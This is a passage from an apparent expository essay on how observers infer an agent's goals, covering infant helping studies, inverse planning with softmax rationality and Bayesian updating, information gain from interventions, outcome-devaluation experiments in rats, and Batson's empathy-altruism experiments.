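To decide between these explanations, the experimenters showed other 8-month-olds a bear that reached straight into an open box for its toy. The hands again swapped the toys, and this time also closed the boxes. When a recorded voice asked these infants whom they liked, they looked for 12.3 seconds at the rabbit that had opened the toy's new box and 8.7 seconds at the other. A preference for imitation would not explain this result, since neither rabbit copied the bear's reach and the infants looked less at the one that went to the bear's old box. It seems that 8-month-olds could identify the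 toy as the goal when the bear reached for it directly, but not when the bear had to open a box first.

Only 16 infants took part in that last comparison. But a general liking for helpers or for lively events would not explain why the two age groups made opposite choices after watching the same show.

### Knowing the goal without helping

Infants can also recognize a goal but fail to act on it. Hobbs and Spelke (2015), in *Goal attributions and instrumental helping at 14 and 24 months of age*, first repeated Woodward's experiment with 14-month-olds and got the same result, so infants of that age apparently recognize which object an actor wants.

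Other toddlers of the same age watched an actor reach repeatedly for one of two objects, such as a ball rather than a teddy bear, and then both objects moved out of her sight and reach. She looked puzzled, held out her hand and asked for help. The toddlers gave her an object on 72% of these trials, so they understood that she wanted something. But on average they gave her the object she had reached for 1.3 times and the other object 1.6 times. Showing them more reaches beforehand did not reliably improve their choices. They chose well only when the actor could see the object she wanted and looked and reached towards it as she asked.

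Two-year-olds did better, giving the wanted object 2.8 times on average and the other object 1.6 times, but they did not reliably choose correctly on their first try.

Hobbs and Spelke consider several reasons for the younger toddlers' failure. The toddlers may have wanted to see the actor do something with the object she had ignored, or thought she would like it just as much. They may have understood each reach without concluding that she would still want the same thing later. Or they may not have understood that helping someone means serving that person's goal. Only the last two reasons concern what the toddlers understood, rather than what they wanted. A researcher who counted only correct helping would miss this difference and wrongly conclude that 14-month-olds cannot tell what a reach is for.

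### Wanting to help, or wanting someone to get help

A child who picks up something an adult has dropped might want to be the one who helps, perhaps to earn credit, or might want the adult to have the object back. Helping achieves both goals, so watching children help cannot show which one they have.

*Young Children Are Intrinsically Motivated to See Others Helped* (Hepach, Vaish and Tomasello, 2012) separated them by having someone else help. Thirty-six two-year-olds saw an adult drop a can while building a tower, or a crayon while drawing, and try but fail to reach it. A third of the children were free to help, and most did. Parents held the others back. Half of the children who were held back saw nobody help, and the other half saw a second adult pick up the object and hand it over.

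The experimenters measured the children's pupils before and after each event, while the children watched the same pattern of coloured bubbles. Pupils widen when a person is aroused, whether the feeling is pleasant or unpleasant.

| What happened | Average increase in pupil size |
|---|---|
| The child was free to help | 4% |
| Another adult helped | 4% |
| Nobody helped | 11% |

Parents restrained the children in the last two groups, so frustration at being held back can't explain the difference between them. Hepach and colleagues concluded that the children wanted the adult to get help and didn't mind who gave it. They reasoned that a child who wanted credit would have stayed aroused after someone else helped.

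That last step is open to question. When another adult hands over the can, the desired outcome occurs, but the child loses the chance to help. A child who wanted to be the helper might stay aroused at having missed that chance, or might calm down because there was nothing left to do. Pupil size alone doesn't show which reaction a credit-seeking child would have.

Another possibility is that the children only wanted to see an interrupted action completed and had no concern for the person. Hepach, Vaish and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Young Children Want to See Others Get the Help They Need*. Children's arousal rose when they saw one adult respond inappropriately to another's need, but not in a comparable non-social scene. This makes it less likely that children only want to see actions completed.

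### When the experimenter is the helper

In the puppet shows, the experimenters scripted the climber, the lion and the bear, and studied the infant who watched. To find out what an agent wants, the experimenter has to put that agent in the climber's place, help or hinder it, and observe what it does next. This method doesn't depend on whether infants prefer helpers, so the failed replication is no objection to it.

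Suppose a real climber keeps going up a hill, and we do not know whether it wants to be at the top or enjoys the climb. Pushing it down does not distinguish the two goals, because it will start again in either case. If the experimenter lifts it to the top instead, a climber that wanted to be there will stay, while one that enjoys climbing may go back down and start over. The experimenter can learn the climber's goal from this response because the lift helps with the first goal but interferes with the second.

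Some experiments with children already have this form. When adults teased infants with a toy or fumbled it, the infants were obstructed, as the climber was, and their impatience was evidence that they wanted the toy. But their impatience also depended on whether the adult seemed unwilling or unable to hand it over. This complicates the inference, because an agent may respond to the person who intervenes as well as to the change in its situation.

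Infants seem to expect such responses. In *The Development of Infants' Sensitivity to Behavioral Intentions*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2015) showed 12-month-olds a circle that got up a hill with another character's help. The infants looked longer when the circle then approached a hinderer than when it approached the helper. They had no such expectation when the helper had tried and failed. A climber that has learned to expect help might also stop climbing and wait for the next push, and an experimenter could easily mistake this for a loss of interest in the top.

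In the door experiment, whenever an elephant lifted a door, the lion went through and grasped the toy behind it, even if it had passed over that toy before. An experimenter who took the elephant's place and opened one door at a time would see the lion take both toys equally readily and learn nothing about its preference. Opening both doors at once would make the lion choose between the toys.

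## Computing a goal from actions by inverse planning

An agent that takes a detour round a barrier gives us some reason to think it wants what lies beyond. The strength of that reason depends on how much trouble the detour is, what else the agent might want, and how often it makes mistakes. Inverse planning combines these considerations into a probability. It reverses ordinary planning, which works out which actions would achieve a given goal. It starts from the actions, calculates how likely they would be under each candidate goal, and favours the goals that make them most likely.

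Csibra and Gergely's principle of rational action has the same structure as inverse planning, but it only sorts actions into sensible and not sensible, whereas inverse planning assigns them a number. Langosco and colleagues used this kind of calculation to estimate whether a path through a grid came from an agent or a fixed rule.

### The calculation

The observer begins with a list of candidate goals and gives each goal $g$ a prior probability $P(g)$, which is how likely the goal seems before the agent acts. If the observer has no reason to favour any goal, all the priors are equal.

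A planner then computes a value $Q_g(s,a)$ for each goal $g$, state $s$ and action $a$. This is the reward the agent can expect, minus any penalties, if it takes that action now and acts well afterwards. In a maze where every step has a penalty of 1, the planner can work backwards from the goal. A square next to the goal has a value of −1, the square behind that has −2, and so on.

An agent that planned perfectly would always take the action with the highest value. But an observer who assumed perfection would rule out the true goal for good after a single wrong step. Most models therefore assume that the agent usually picks better actions and sometimes picks worse ones:

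$$P(a \mid s,g) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q_g(s,a'))}.$$

This is the softmax or Boltzmann rule. The rationality parameter $\beta$ describes how reliably the agent picks better actions. At $\beta = 0$ it chooses at random, and when $\beta$ is large it almost always picks the best action.

Finally, Bayes' rule combines the priors with the observed actions:

$$P(g \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(g) \prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t, g).$$

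The symbol $\propto$ means that the observer rescales the results to add up to one. Each action multiplies the odds between two goals by the ratio of its probabilities under them. If both goals make an action equally likely, the ratio is one and the odds don't change.

### A wall in the corridor

Suppose the corridor with a box at the right-hand end also has a noisy fan at the left end, where the agent starts its walk. The agent may want to reach the box (goal 1) or to get away from the fan (goal 2). Each goal starts with a probability of 0.5. The walk has the same value under both goals, so the probabilities stay at 0.5 however many times the agent makes it.

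Now the experimenter puts a wall across the middle of the corridor. The only way round it is a side passage that starts back beside the fan. Let stopping at the wall have a value of 0. If the agent wants the box, the detour is worth +4, because the box is worth more than the effort. If it wants to escape the noise, the detour is worth −2, because the agent would have to go back through the noise to reach a spot that is only slightly quieter. With $\beta = 1$,

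$$P(\text{detour} \mid g_1) = \frac{e^{4}}{e^{4}+e^{0}} \approx 0.982, \qquad P(\text{detour} \mid g_2) = \frac{e^{-2}}{e^{-2}+e^{0}} \approx 0.119.$$

If the agent takes the detour, the probability that it wants the box becomes

$$P(g_1 \mid \text{detour}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.982}{0.5 \times 0.982 + 0.5 \times 0.119} \approx 0.89.$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, the two likelihoods are 0.881 and 0.269, and the answer falls to 0.77. The agent's actions are the same in both cases, and only the observer's assumption about its rationality differs.

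| Assumed $\beta$ | Probability that it wants the box, after a detour | Probability that it wants the box, after it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.0003 |

In this example, stopping is stronger evidence than the detour. An agent that wanted the box would rarely pass up a gain of 4, but an agent escaping the noise might fairly often make a mistake that loses it only 2. The calculation can also go badly wrong. If the agent wants the box but stops because it doesn't know about the side passage, an observer who assumes $\beta = 1$ will give its real goal a probability of 0.02 (last column).

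A value of $\beta$ is meaningful only for a fixed reward scale, because doubling every $Q$ and halving $\beta$ gives the same predictions.

### How rational should the observer assume the agent is?

Researchers who infer rewards from human behaviour often leave $\beta$ at 1 or pick another value by rule of thumb. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested this practice by trying to recover rewards from the behaviour of simulated people whose rewards and $\beta$ were known. When the simulated people made many mistakes, assuming $\beta = 1$ gave much worse results than estimating $\beta$ from data.

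Overestimating $\beta$ did more harm than underestimating it, and a short proof shows why. If the agent never makes a mistake, its true reward function is among the best explanations of its choices whatever $\beta$ the observer assumes. But if the agent makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises. This happens in the last column of the table if the agent that stopped did want the box.

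Ghosal and colleagues recommend calibration, in which the observer gives people a reward function to pursue, watches how well they do, and fits $\beta$ to the result. In their experiments, twenty pieces of feedback were enough to do this. An observer could calibrate any agent that accepts tasks, but would have to assume that the agent is as careful with assigned goals as with its own. Their simulations suggest that the best kind of evidence depends on $\beta$. When people made many mistakes, asking them to choose between two courses of action revealed more than watching them carry out a task.

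One value of $\beta$ can describe how often an agent makes mistakes, but not what kind it makes. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of an agent that can see only a few steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward because a better one is out of sight. A softmax observer concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one, or more. In the paper's simulations, using the wrong model of the agent's irrationality hurt the inference far more than the irrationality itself did. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes a partial remedy for systems that learn a reward function from people's choices between pairs of AI outputs. It gives each choice its own $\beta$, so that choices likely to reflect a bias count for less.

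### Do people infer goals this way?

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether the calculation matches human judgments. Sixteen people watched a film of a small circle moving through a maze and leaving a trail. The maze contained three possible goals, marked A, B and C, and a wall that rose from the bottom edge. The experimenters described the circle as an intelligent alien heading for one of the letters. They paused the film partway through and asked how likely each letter was to be its goal.

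A was in the top right corner and B was in the bottom right, both beyond the wall. When the wall was solid, the shortest way to either letter went over the top of it, so people who saw the circle take that route rated A and B about equally. When the wall had a gap, people who saw the same route rated B lower, because a circle heading for B could have gone through the gap. The unused gap affected how people interpreted the path, much as the side passage does in the corridor.

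Baker and colleagues compared four models. One assumed a single fixed goal, another let the goal change after any step, and another allowed one stop on the way to a final goal. The last, a simple heuristic, assumed the circle was probably heading for whatever its latest move pointed towards. In a second experiment, people saw a whole path and judged what the goal had been at an earlier moment. In the third, they saw up to four complete paths and predicted which of two new routes the circle would take. The table gives each model's correlation with people's judgments.

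| Model | Goal judged partway | Earlier goal judged afterwards | New route predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A final goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Heuristic based on the latest move | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The first column is weak evidence that people do anything as elaborate as inverse planning, because the heuristic did almost as well as the best model. All four models made similar predictions on most paths, but they disagreed when the whole path favoured one goal and the latest step did not. For example, when the circle had gone round a wall with a gap and its latest step suited A and B equally, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B. The heuristic did not use the earlier part of the path, so it rated them about equally.

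The third experiment separated the models much more clearly. When several paths from different starting points bent through the same spot, people came to expect the next path to pass through it too. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route. The changing-goal model treated each bend as a change of goal, so it predicted further changes at arbitrary places.

A model that allows stops on the way could explain any path perfectly by treating every square as a stop. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues gave goals with a stop a lower prior probability, so the model inferred a stop only when one explained a large or repeated detour. Such an inference can show that the circle meant to visit a place, but not whether the visit was a means to the final goal or a separate errand.

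Fitting these models to people's judgments also gives a value of $\beta$, but that value describes the observers. The changing-goal model fitted best with $\beta = 2$ in the first experiment and $\beta = 0.5$ in the second, although the circles followed the same paths. Baker and colleagues suggest that people assumed the aliens were more erratic the second time because the instructions said that scientists were not sure how the aliens decide where to go. Another possible reason is that the second task was harder.

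The same kind of model can predict when people think an agent is worth watching. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, had people play a treasure hunt in which they could watch a better-informed player for a small penalty. In one map, players watched for 2.86 steps on average before the other player's route revealed what they needed to know. When the experimenters added two more places where the needed object might be, players watched for 7.0 steps. Across all the maps, the model's predicted watching times had a correlation of 0.83 with the actual times.

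### Helping and hindering as goals

A goal in a maze can be a place, but a helper's goal depends on someone else's. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, defined helping and hindering by building one agent's reward into another's. If agent $j$ is helping or hindering agent $i$, its reward is

$$R_j(s,a_j) = \rho\, \mathbb{E}[R_i(s,a_i)] - c(s,a_j),$$

where $\mathbb{E}[R_i]$ is the reward that $j$ expects $i$ to get and $c$ is the cost of $j$'s own action. The number $\rho$ is positive for a helper and negative for a hinderer. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) adds the neutral case, in which $\rho = 0$. Hamlin and colleagues used the same idea in their model of the helpful elephant.

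A helper of this kind has to predict what the other agent will do, so its planner contains a simpler model of the other agent's planner. An observer usually doesn't know either agent's goal and has to infer both at once. The observer considers every goal that $i$ might have and calculates how much $j$'s actions would help or hinder it.

Ullman and colleagues tested the model against the judgments of 20 adults, who watched a large agent and a small agent move around a maze containing a flower and a tree. The large agent could push the small one and move boulders. The participants judged whether the large agent wanted the flower, wanted the tree, or meant to help or hinder the small agent. The experimenters compared inverse planning with a model that used ten visual cues, such as how far each agent was from each object. They fitted the cue weights to the participants' own judgments, which gave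 the cue model an advantage.

| Judgment about the large agent | Correlation with inverse planning | Correlation with the cue model |
|---|---|---|
| It wants the flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| It wants the tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| It is helping | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| It is hindering | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| All judgments | 0.83 | 0.77 |

The cue model was slightly better at identifying which object the large agent wanted, but it often failed to distinguish helping from hindering. Pushing someone, clearing a boulder and stepping aside look very different but can all be ways to help, and a push can also hinder. The cue model also generalized poorly to new situations. When the experimenters fitted it to scenes without moving boulders and tested it on scenes with them, its correlation with people's judgments fell to 0.42.

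The inverse planning model's inferences differed from people's judgments in one case. The small agent was about to enter the room with the flower, and the large agent pushed it one step closer before leaving for the tree. People judged this as help, but the model didn't classify it that way because the small agent was about to get there anyway and the push took the large agent some effort. Ullman and colleagues point out that people often help others with goals that are unlikely to succeed, which a model based on expected reward cannot explain.

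*Incorporating Rich Social Interactions Into MDPs* (2021) extends this approach to more social goals, including competition. Its model identified the social goal correctly 72.6% of the time, compared with 45.7% for an ordinary inverse-planning model. People did better than both models.

Later work has narrowed the gap between inverse planning and purely visual methods. Malik and Isik (2023), in *Relational visual representations underlie human social interaction recognition*, trained a neural network on the positions and movements of animated agents and on which agents and objects were touching. On videos like those in its training, the network was better than an inverse-planning model at predicting whether people would call an interaction friendly, neutral or adversarial. The inverse-planning model was better on videos with new layouts and new goals, but it needed thousands of times as much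 computing power.

People may use both methods. In *Bottom-up and generative computations uniquely explain neural responses across the social brain*, Malik, Kim and colleagues (2026) scanned 25 people as they watched such videos. The visual model and the inverse planning model each explained some brain activity that the other did not. The visual model's match with brain activity peaked earlier in the videos, while the inverse planning model's match built up gradually.

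### Agents that plan badly

The softmax rule assumes that an agent knows the value of every option but sometimes picks a worse one. It doesn't model an agent that works out the values incorrectly. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models agents that fail to look far enough ahead.

Their agent looks for a promising partial plan within a limited search budget that varies at random, carries the plan out, and then plans again. The observer keeps many hypotheses, each combining a goal with a partial plan. As the agent acts, the observer extends these plans and gives less weight to hypotheses that predicted different actions. This also saves computation, because the observer doesn't have to find the perfect plan for every goal in advance.

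In one puzzle from *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021), an agent has to collect a gem from behind locked doors, and each key works only once. An agent that doesn't think ahead may use its only key on the first of two doors and get stuck at the second. People who watched an agent do this while trying to reach a red gem recognized its goal as soon as it opened the first door. At the same moment, a softmax model lowered the probability of the red gem, because a perfect planner that wanted the red gem would never have used the key there. The model gave a higher probability to a yellow gem, which the agent could still reach without a key.

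Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their model with the judgments of eight people who watched ten runs of the puzzle, six of them with poor or failed plans. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a softmax model. Eight people is a small sample, but Alanqary and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 with 18 people.

They also modelled agents that temporarily confuse their own goal. When an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell "paer", people guessed that it meant "pear". The softmax model rated words such as "reap" as more likely, which the agent could reach from "paer" in fewer moves. But when the agent's only mistakes were slips in carrying out a good plan, simpler models matched people's judgments slightly better than the richer model did.

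### Costs that depend on a relationship

In all these mazes, an action costs effort. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, added the discomfort of doing something too intimate for the relationship. The cost of an action that two people take together is

$$C(a) = \text{effort}(a) + \text{risk}(a)\,(1-I)^{\gamma},$$

where $\text{risk}(a)$ is how vulnerable the action makes them to each other, $I$ is how intimate they are, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly intimacy reduces the discomfort.

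Suppose two people take bites from the same burrito. They may be close or very hungry, or the nearest knife may be too far away. In experiments with 1,554 participants, people inferred less intimacy from the shared burrito when the pair badly wanted the food or when cutting it in half would have been difficult. When participants knew that the relationship was formal, they inferred that the pair really wanted the burrito.

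The full model's correlations with people's average judgments were about 0.99. A version without discomfort could not infer intimacy. A version with only discomfort got the direction of the intimacy judgments right, but didn't adjust them for hunger or effort. Weights estimated from stories about food also predicted judgments about sharing a bed, a towel or a secret, with a correlation of 0.977. These figures probably overstate the model's accuracy somewhat, because Chen and colleagues averaged over stories before computing the correlations and adjusted the model after seeing the data.

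An action is informative only when compared with what the agent could have done instead. A maze's layout determines these options, but a story about a burrito doesn't specify them, so Chen and colleagues used a language model to list the alternatives and rate the effort and risk of each. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) also uses a language model to build the model of the agent, so that it can infer beliefs as well as goals.

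### Agreeing with people and being right

Most of the correlations above measure how well a model matches people's judgments about goals, and they would be just as high if those judgments were wrong. The circles in Baker's mazes had no goals, and Chen's burrito eaters are fictional, so there were no real goals to check the judgments against. Baker and colleagues suggest that people's model of action may be simpler than the way people really act, just as intuitive physics is simpler than physics.

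A simulator generated Malik and Isik's 500 videos after assigning the agents friendly, neutral or adversarial goals, so people's judgments can be checked against those goals. People's most common rating matched the assigned goals in 114 of the 129 friendly videos and 67 of the 75 adversarial ones, but in only 96 of the 296 neutral ones. They rated 80 of the other neutral videos as friendly and 120 as adversarial, so a model that agreed perfectly with people would have been wrong about the assigned goals in those 200 videos. Some of these ratings may not be mistakes, since the experimenters asked about the interaction rather than the goals. For example, two agents that each want to move a ball to the same place are working together even if neither cares about the other.

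Researchers can check whether inverse planning identifies the right goals by testing it on agents whose goals they know. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested their method on simulated agents and five people. Three-quarters of the way through each of the people's runs, the method's top guess was correct in 79% of runs in the gem puzzle, which had three possible goals, and 73% in the block puzzle, which had five. Both rates are well above chance, although the method's model of planning only approximated how people plan.

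The simulated agents show how much that approximation matters. When agents in the block puzzle planned as the method assumed, its top guess was correct 87% of the time. When they judged their progress much more crudely, accuracy fell to 43%. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues attribute part of this drop to the difficulty of inferring anything from highly random behaviour. In the gem puzzle, accuracy rose from 73% to 90% when the agents planned better than the method assumed.

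In all these tests, the true goal was on the list of candidates. If it isn't, the probabilities still add up to one, so the calculation can give a wrong goal a high probability. Suppose someone has told the agent in the corridor to get to the right-hand end by any route. The agent will take the detour, and an observer who has considered only the box and the fan will assign a probability of 0.89 to the box being its goal. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) replaces the fixed list with short computer programs that can describe a much wider range of goals. But these programs describe goals in terms of the objects in a scene, so they would presumably also miss an instruction the agent received beforehand.

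## Choosing an intervention that separates rival goals

The best intervention depends on which goals the observer needs to tell apart. Suppose a woman waters her neighbour's potted tomato plants with a hose every evening while the neighbour is away. She may want the plants to be healthy, enjoy watering them, or care only about the tomatoes, which the neighbour has said she can pick. She may also be acting out of habit or following the neighbour's note asking her to water them. The table lists five changes an experimenter could make and what the woman would probably do in each case.

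| Change | Wants healthy plants | Enjoys watering them | Wants the tomatoes | Waters from habit | Follows the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Block the route:** the hose bursts, but there is a watering can in the shed | Uses the can | Uses the can | Uses the can | Goes to the hose, then gives up | Uses the can |
| **Raise the cost:** mosquitoes fill the garden | Continues if the plants are worth the bites | Continues if the pleasure is worth the bites | Continues if the tomatoes are worth the bites | Changes little at first | Continues if keeping her word is worth the bites |
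| **Move the target:** the pots are now across the garden | Waters the pots | Waters the pots | Waters the pots | Waters the empty spot | Waters the pots |
| **Supply the outcome:** someone else has just watered the plants | Leaves them alone | Waters them again, or finds others to water | Leaves them alone | Waters them again | Depends on how she reads the note |
| **Make the outcome worthless:** a builder will throw the plants away tonight | Stops | Waters them anyway | Stops | Waters them anyway | Waters them unless the neighbour withdraws the request |

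The burst hose and the moved pots show whether she is acting out of habit, but they don't distinguish between the other four explanations. The mosquitoes show how much she will put up with, as the increasingly high barriers did in the experiments with infants, but not her goal. If someone else has already watered the plants, she will act differently depending on whether she wants them healthy or enjoys the work.

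None of the five changes separates wanting healthy plants from wanting tomatoes, because she needs healthy plants in either case. The experimenter can separate these goals by giving her a crate of tomatoes. If tomatoes were all she wanted, she can now stop watering.

Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, illustrate the same test with an office story. Suzie, who loves music, is being unusually attentive to her well-off colleague Frank, who wonders whether she likes him or wants him to take her to a concert. Then her father sends her two tickets. If she walks past Frank and invites John, Frank can conclude that she wanted the concert. Batson and Shaw draw a two-step method from this, in which the observer first lists the agent's possible goals, then changes the situation so that the agent can achieve one without the others. The first step is necessary because Frank could interpret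 Suzie's choice correctly only if he had already thought of the concert as a possible goal.

### Why an obstacle cannot show where a goal came from

When the hose bursts, the woman who follows the note does the same as the woman who wants healthy plants. The same will happen with any obstacle, because in inverse planning the probability of an action depends on the reward function and the environment, and it makes no difference where the reward function came from. So if an instruction gives one agent the same reward function that another agent has of its own accord, then

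$$P(a \mid s, \text{assigned}) = P(a \mid s, \text{intrinsic})$$

for every state and action, and the odds stay where they were however ingenious the detour.

This assumes both agents are equally careful. An agent might try harder for its own goals than for assigned ones, but an observer could use that difference only after learning how hard the agent usually tries.

Supplying the outcome separates goals that look alike when the agent works around an obstacle. It can also show how the woman understands her instructions. She will leave wet plants alone if she takes the note to mean "keep the plants watered", but will water them again if she takes it to mean "water them every evening". Supplying the outcome does not reveal where a goal came from, however. To find out whether she would care for the plants without the note, the experimenter has to change or remove it, as researchers do with the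 prompts of language models.

### How much an intervention can teach

Expected information gain is the amount by which an intervention will, on average, reduce the observer's uncertainty about the goal. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

$$H(G) = -\sum_g P(g)\log_2 P(g).$$

It is zero when the observer is certain and one bit when two goals are equally likely. The expected information gain of an intervention $e$ is the entropy now minus the average entropy after seeing the outcome $o$:

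$$\text{EIG}(e) = H(G) - \sum_o P(o \mid e)\, H(G \mid o, e).$$

Suppose the observer thinks it equally likely that the woman wants healthy plants and that she enjoys watering them. The starting entropy is one bit. If the hose bursts, she will use the can with a probability of 0.9 under either goal. Whatever she does, the two goals remain equally likely, so

$$\text{EIG}(\text{burst hose}) = 1 - (0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 1) = 0.$$

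Now suppose that someone else has watered the plants. She will water them again with a probability of 0.1 if she wants healthy plants and 0.9 if she enjoys watering. Either result leaves one goal with a probability of 0.9 and the other with 0.1, which is an entropy of 0.469 bits, so

$$\text{EIG}(\text{plants already wet}) = 1 - (0.5 \times 0.469 + 0.5 \times 0.469) = 0.531.$$

Whether an intervention is informative depends on which goals the observer is trying to tell apart. Repeating the burst hose a hundred times would teach the observer nothing about these two goals. If the question were instead whether she waters from enjoyment or from habit, the burst hose would be informative but the wet plants would not, since she would water them either way.

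The gain also depends on what the observer already believes. If the observer is 99% sure that she wants healthy plants, the expected gain from the wet plants falls to about 0.025 bits. If she then watered them again, the probability that she enjoys watering would rise from 1% to 8%. That result would leave the observer less certain than before, which can happen because the expected gain is an average over possible results. An experimenter who can run several tests might choose the test with the highest expected gain each time.

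### Disturbing a quantity to see whether the agent restores it

William Powers, an American control theorist, turned obstruction into a general procedure called the test for the controlled variable. The experimenter guesses which quantity the agent is trying to keep at some level, then disturbs it and works out how much it would change if the agent did nothing. If the quantity changes about that much, the agent is not controlling it. If it changes much less because the agent's actions cancel the disturbance, the guess was probably right.

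A thermostat passes this test for room temperature. When someone opens a window in winter, the heating comes on and keeps the room nearly as warm as before. The thermostat also responds to help, turning the heating off when the sun warms the room. But if someone puts a candle under the thermostat, the heating turns off and the rest of the room gets cold. The thermostat was controlling the temperature at its own sensor, which is usually the same as the room's.

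Someone else chose the thermostat's target temperature, so it is also an agent, in a very thin sense, that counteracts every disturbance to an assigned goal.

People may adopt a slightly different goal from the one they were given. Mindreadings' *Just Following Instructions* describes an experiment in which people were asked to control the size of a disk on a screen that also showed other disks. They appeared to do this while the other disks stayed the same, but varying those disks showed that people were controlling the target disk's size relative to the others. An experimenter who assumed that the instruction described people's goal could have discovered the mistake only by varying something the instruction did not mention.

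### Making the outcome worthless

Telling the woman that a builder will throw the plants away gives her a reason to stop. Experimenters can't tell a rat something like this, so they change how it feels about its food.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them another type for free. They then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. Experiments of this kind create the aversion by injecting rats with lithium chloride, which makes them ill, after they eat the food. When the rats could press the lever again, the group with an aversion to the earned food pressed it less than the control group did.

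The lever delivered no food during this test. If it had, even a rat pressing from habit could have learned to stop after a few unpleasant mouthfuls. Instead, the rats had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing produced this food and that the food was now disgusting. The control group had developed an equally strong aversion, so neither a general loss of appetite nor a memory of being ill would explain the difference.

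A rat that keeps pressing for worthless food seems to be acting from habit. Psychologists have often reported this after long training, but Rescorla and Colwill (1985) found otherwise in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) investigated another reason why a rat might keep pressing.

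Sixteen thirsty rats learned to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. Half were injected with lithium chloride straight afterwards to put them off the sugar, and half were injected six hours later, too late to have that effect. In a test the next day without any sugar, the rats injected straight away performed the second action less often than the others, but the first action just as often.

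A second experiment suggests that the first action was not a habit, although it had looked like one. All the rats received the injection straight away, and half of them then tasted the sugar water again before the test. These rats performed the first action less often than rats that had tasted only plain water. Apparently the rats did not know that they had come to dislike the sugar water until they tasted it again, so until then they had no reason to stop working for it.

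The quick drop in the second action is not clear evidence of a goal either. Balleine and colleagues attribute it to a Pavlovian process, in which learned signals of food drive behaviour regardless of what the action achieves. Testing only the second action would have overstated how goal-directed the rats were, and testing only the first would have understated it. Similarly, the woman with the hose will stop only if she has heard about the builder.

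To devalue an instrumental goal, the experimenter only has to stop it from leading to whatever the agent wants it for. The agent wants an ultimate goal for its own sake, so the experimenter has to change the agent itself, as the lithium chloride changed the rats.

### Offering an easy way out

People who help someone in distress may want to end that person's suffering or their own discomfort at seeing it. Helping does both, so Daniel Batson and his colleagues separated the two goals by letting some people end their discomfort without helping.

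The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* describes one of these experiments. Students watched what they believed was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks. She was clearly suffering, and the experimenter asked whether they would take her place. Some students could leave if they refused, while others would have to watch eight more trials. The experimenters also varied how much empathy students felt by giving them a questionnaire in which Elaine's values and interests were very like their own or very different.

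If students helped only to relieve their own discomfort, those who could leave should have helped less often, however much empathy they felt. If empathy made them want to end Elaine's suffering, then students who felt a lot of it should have helped even when they could leave. The two accounts make different predictions only for people who feel a lot of empathy and have an easy way out. In this experiment and several like it, these people helped at a high rate.

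Leaving the room might not end the discomfort, though, because people who feel strongly for Elaine may expect to keep thinking about her afterwards. The students may therefore still have seen helping as a way to get relief, even though the experimenters thought they had removed that benefit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 2009 experiment by Stocks and colleagues addressed this by varying how easy it seemed to escape the thoughts. Empathy was still associated with helping when escaping them seemed easy.

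The result changed when Batson's team told people that the shocks would be "clearly painful but not harmful". Even those who felt a lot of empathy then tended to leave if they could. Their concern may still have been unselfish, because someone can want another person's suffering to end and want even more to avoid severe pain. When helping requires a large sacrifice, a refusal is only evidence about how strong a goal is.

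Other experiments tested whether people want to be the one who helps. In one that Batson and Shaw describe, participants expected a chance to save someone from shocks without sacrificing anything themselves. Some then learned that they would not get the chance, and some learned that the threat had gone anyway. Among people who felt a lot of empathy, mood improved more when the victim was safe, no matter who or what was responsible. Hepach and colleagues later used the same logic with two-year-olds.

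An obstacle can also separate two goals if it blocks only one of them. In another of the experiments, people could offer to take someone's remaining shocks but had to pass a test first. Some heard that most students passed it, and others that most failed. Someone who only wants to avoid guilt can volunteer for the hard test and then not try, since nobody can blame them for failing it. People with little empathy did worse on the test when they believed it was hard, and people with a lot of empathy did better.

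Batson and Shaw conclude that empathy produces a truly altruistic motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more cautious because the list of rival explanations may be incomplete. Batson's team ran experiments in which nobody else would know if a participant refused to help, which ruled out fear of other people's disapproval, but a participant could still have helped for fear that God would punish a refusal. Participants may also have been following a social norm, which is neither selfish nor altruistic. Most of the experiments were also small. One with 680 participants confirmed that people who feel more empathy help more, but both sides already accept that and disagree about why.

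### Moving the target and counting accidental successes

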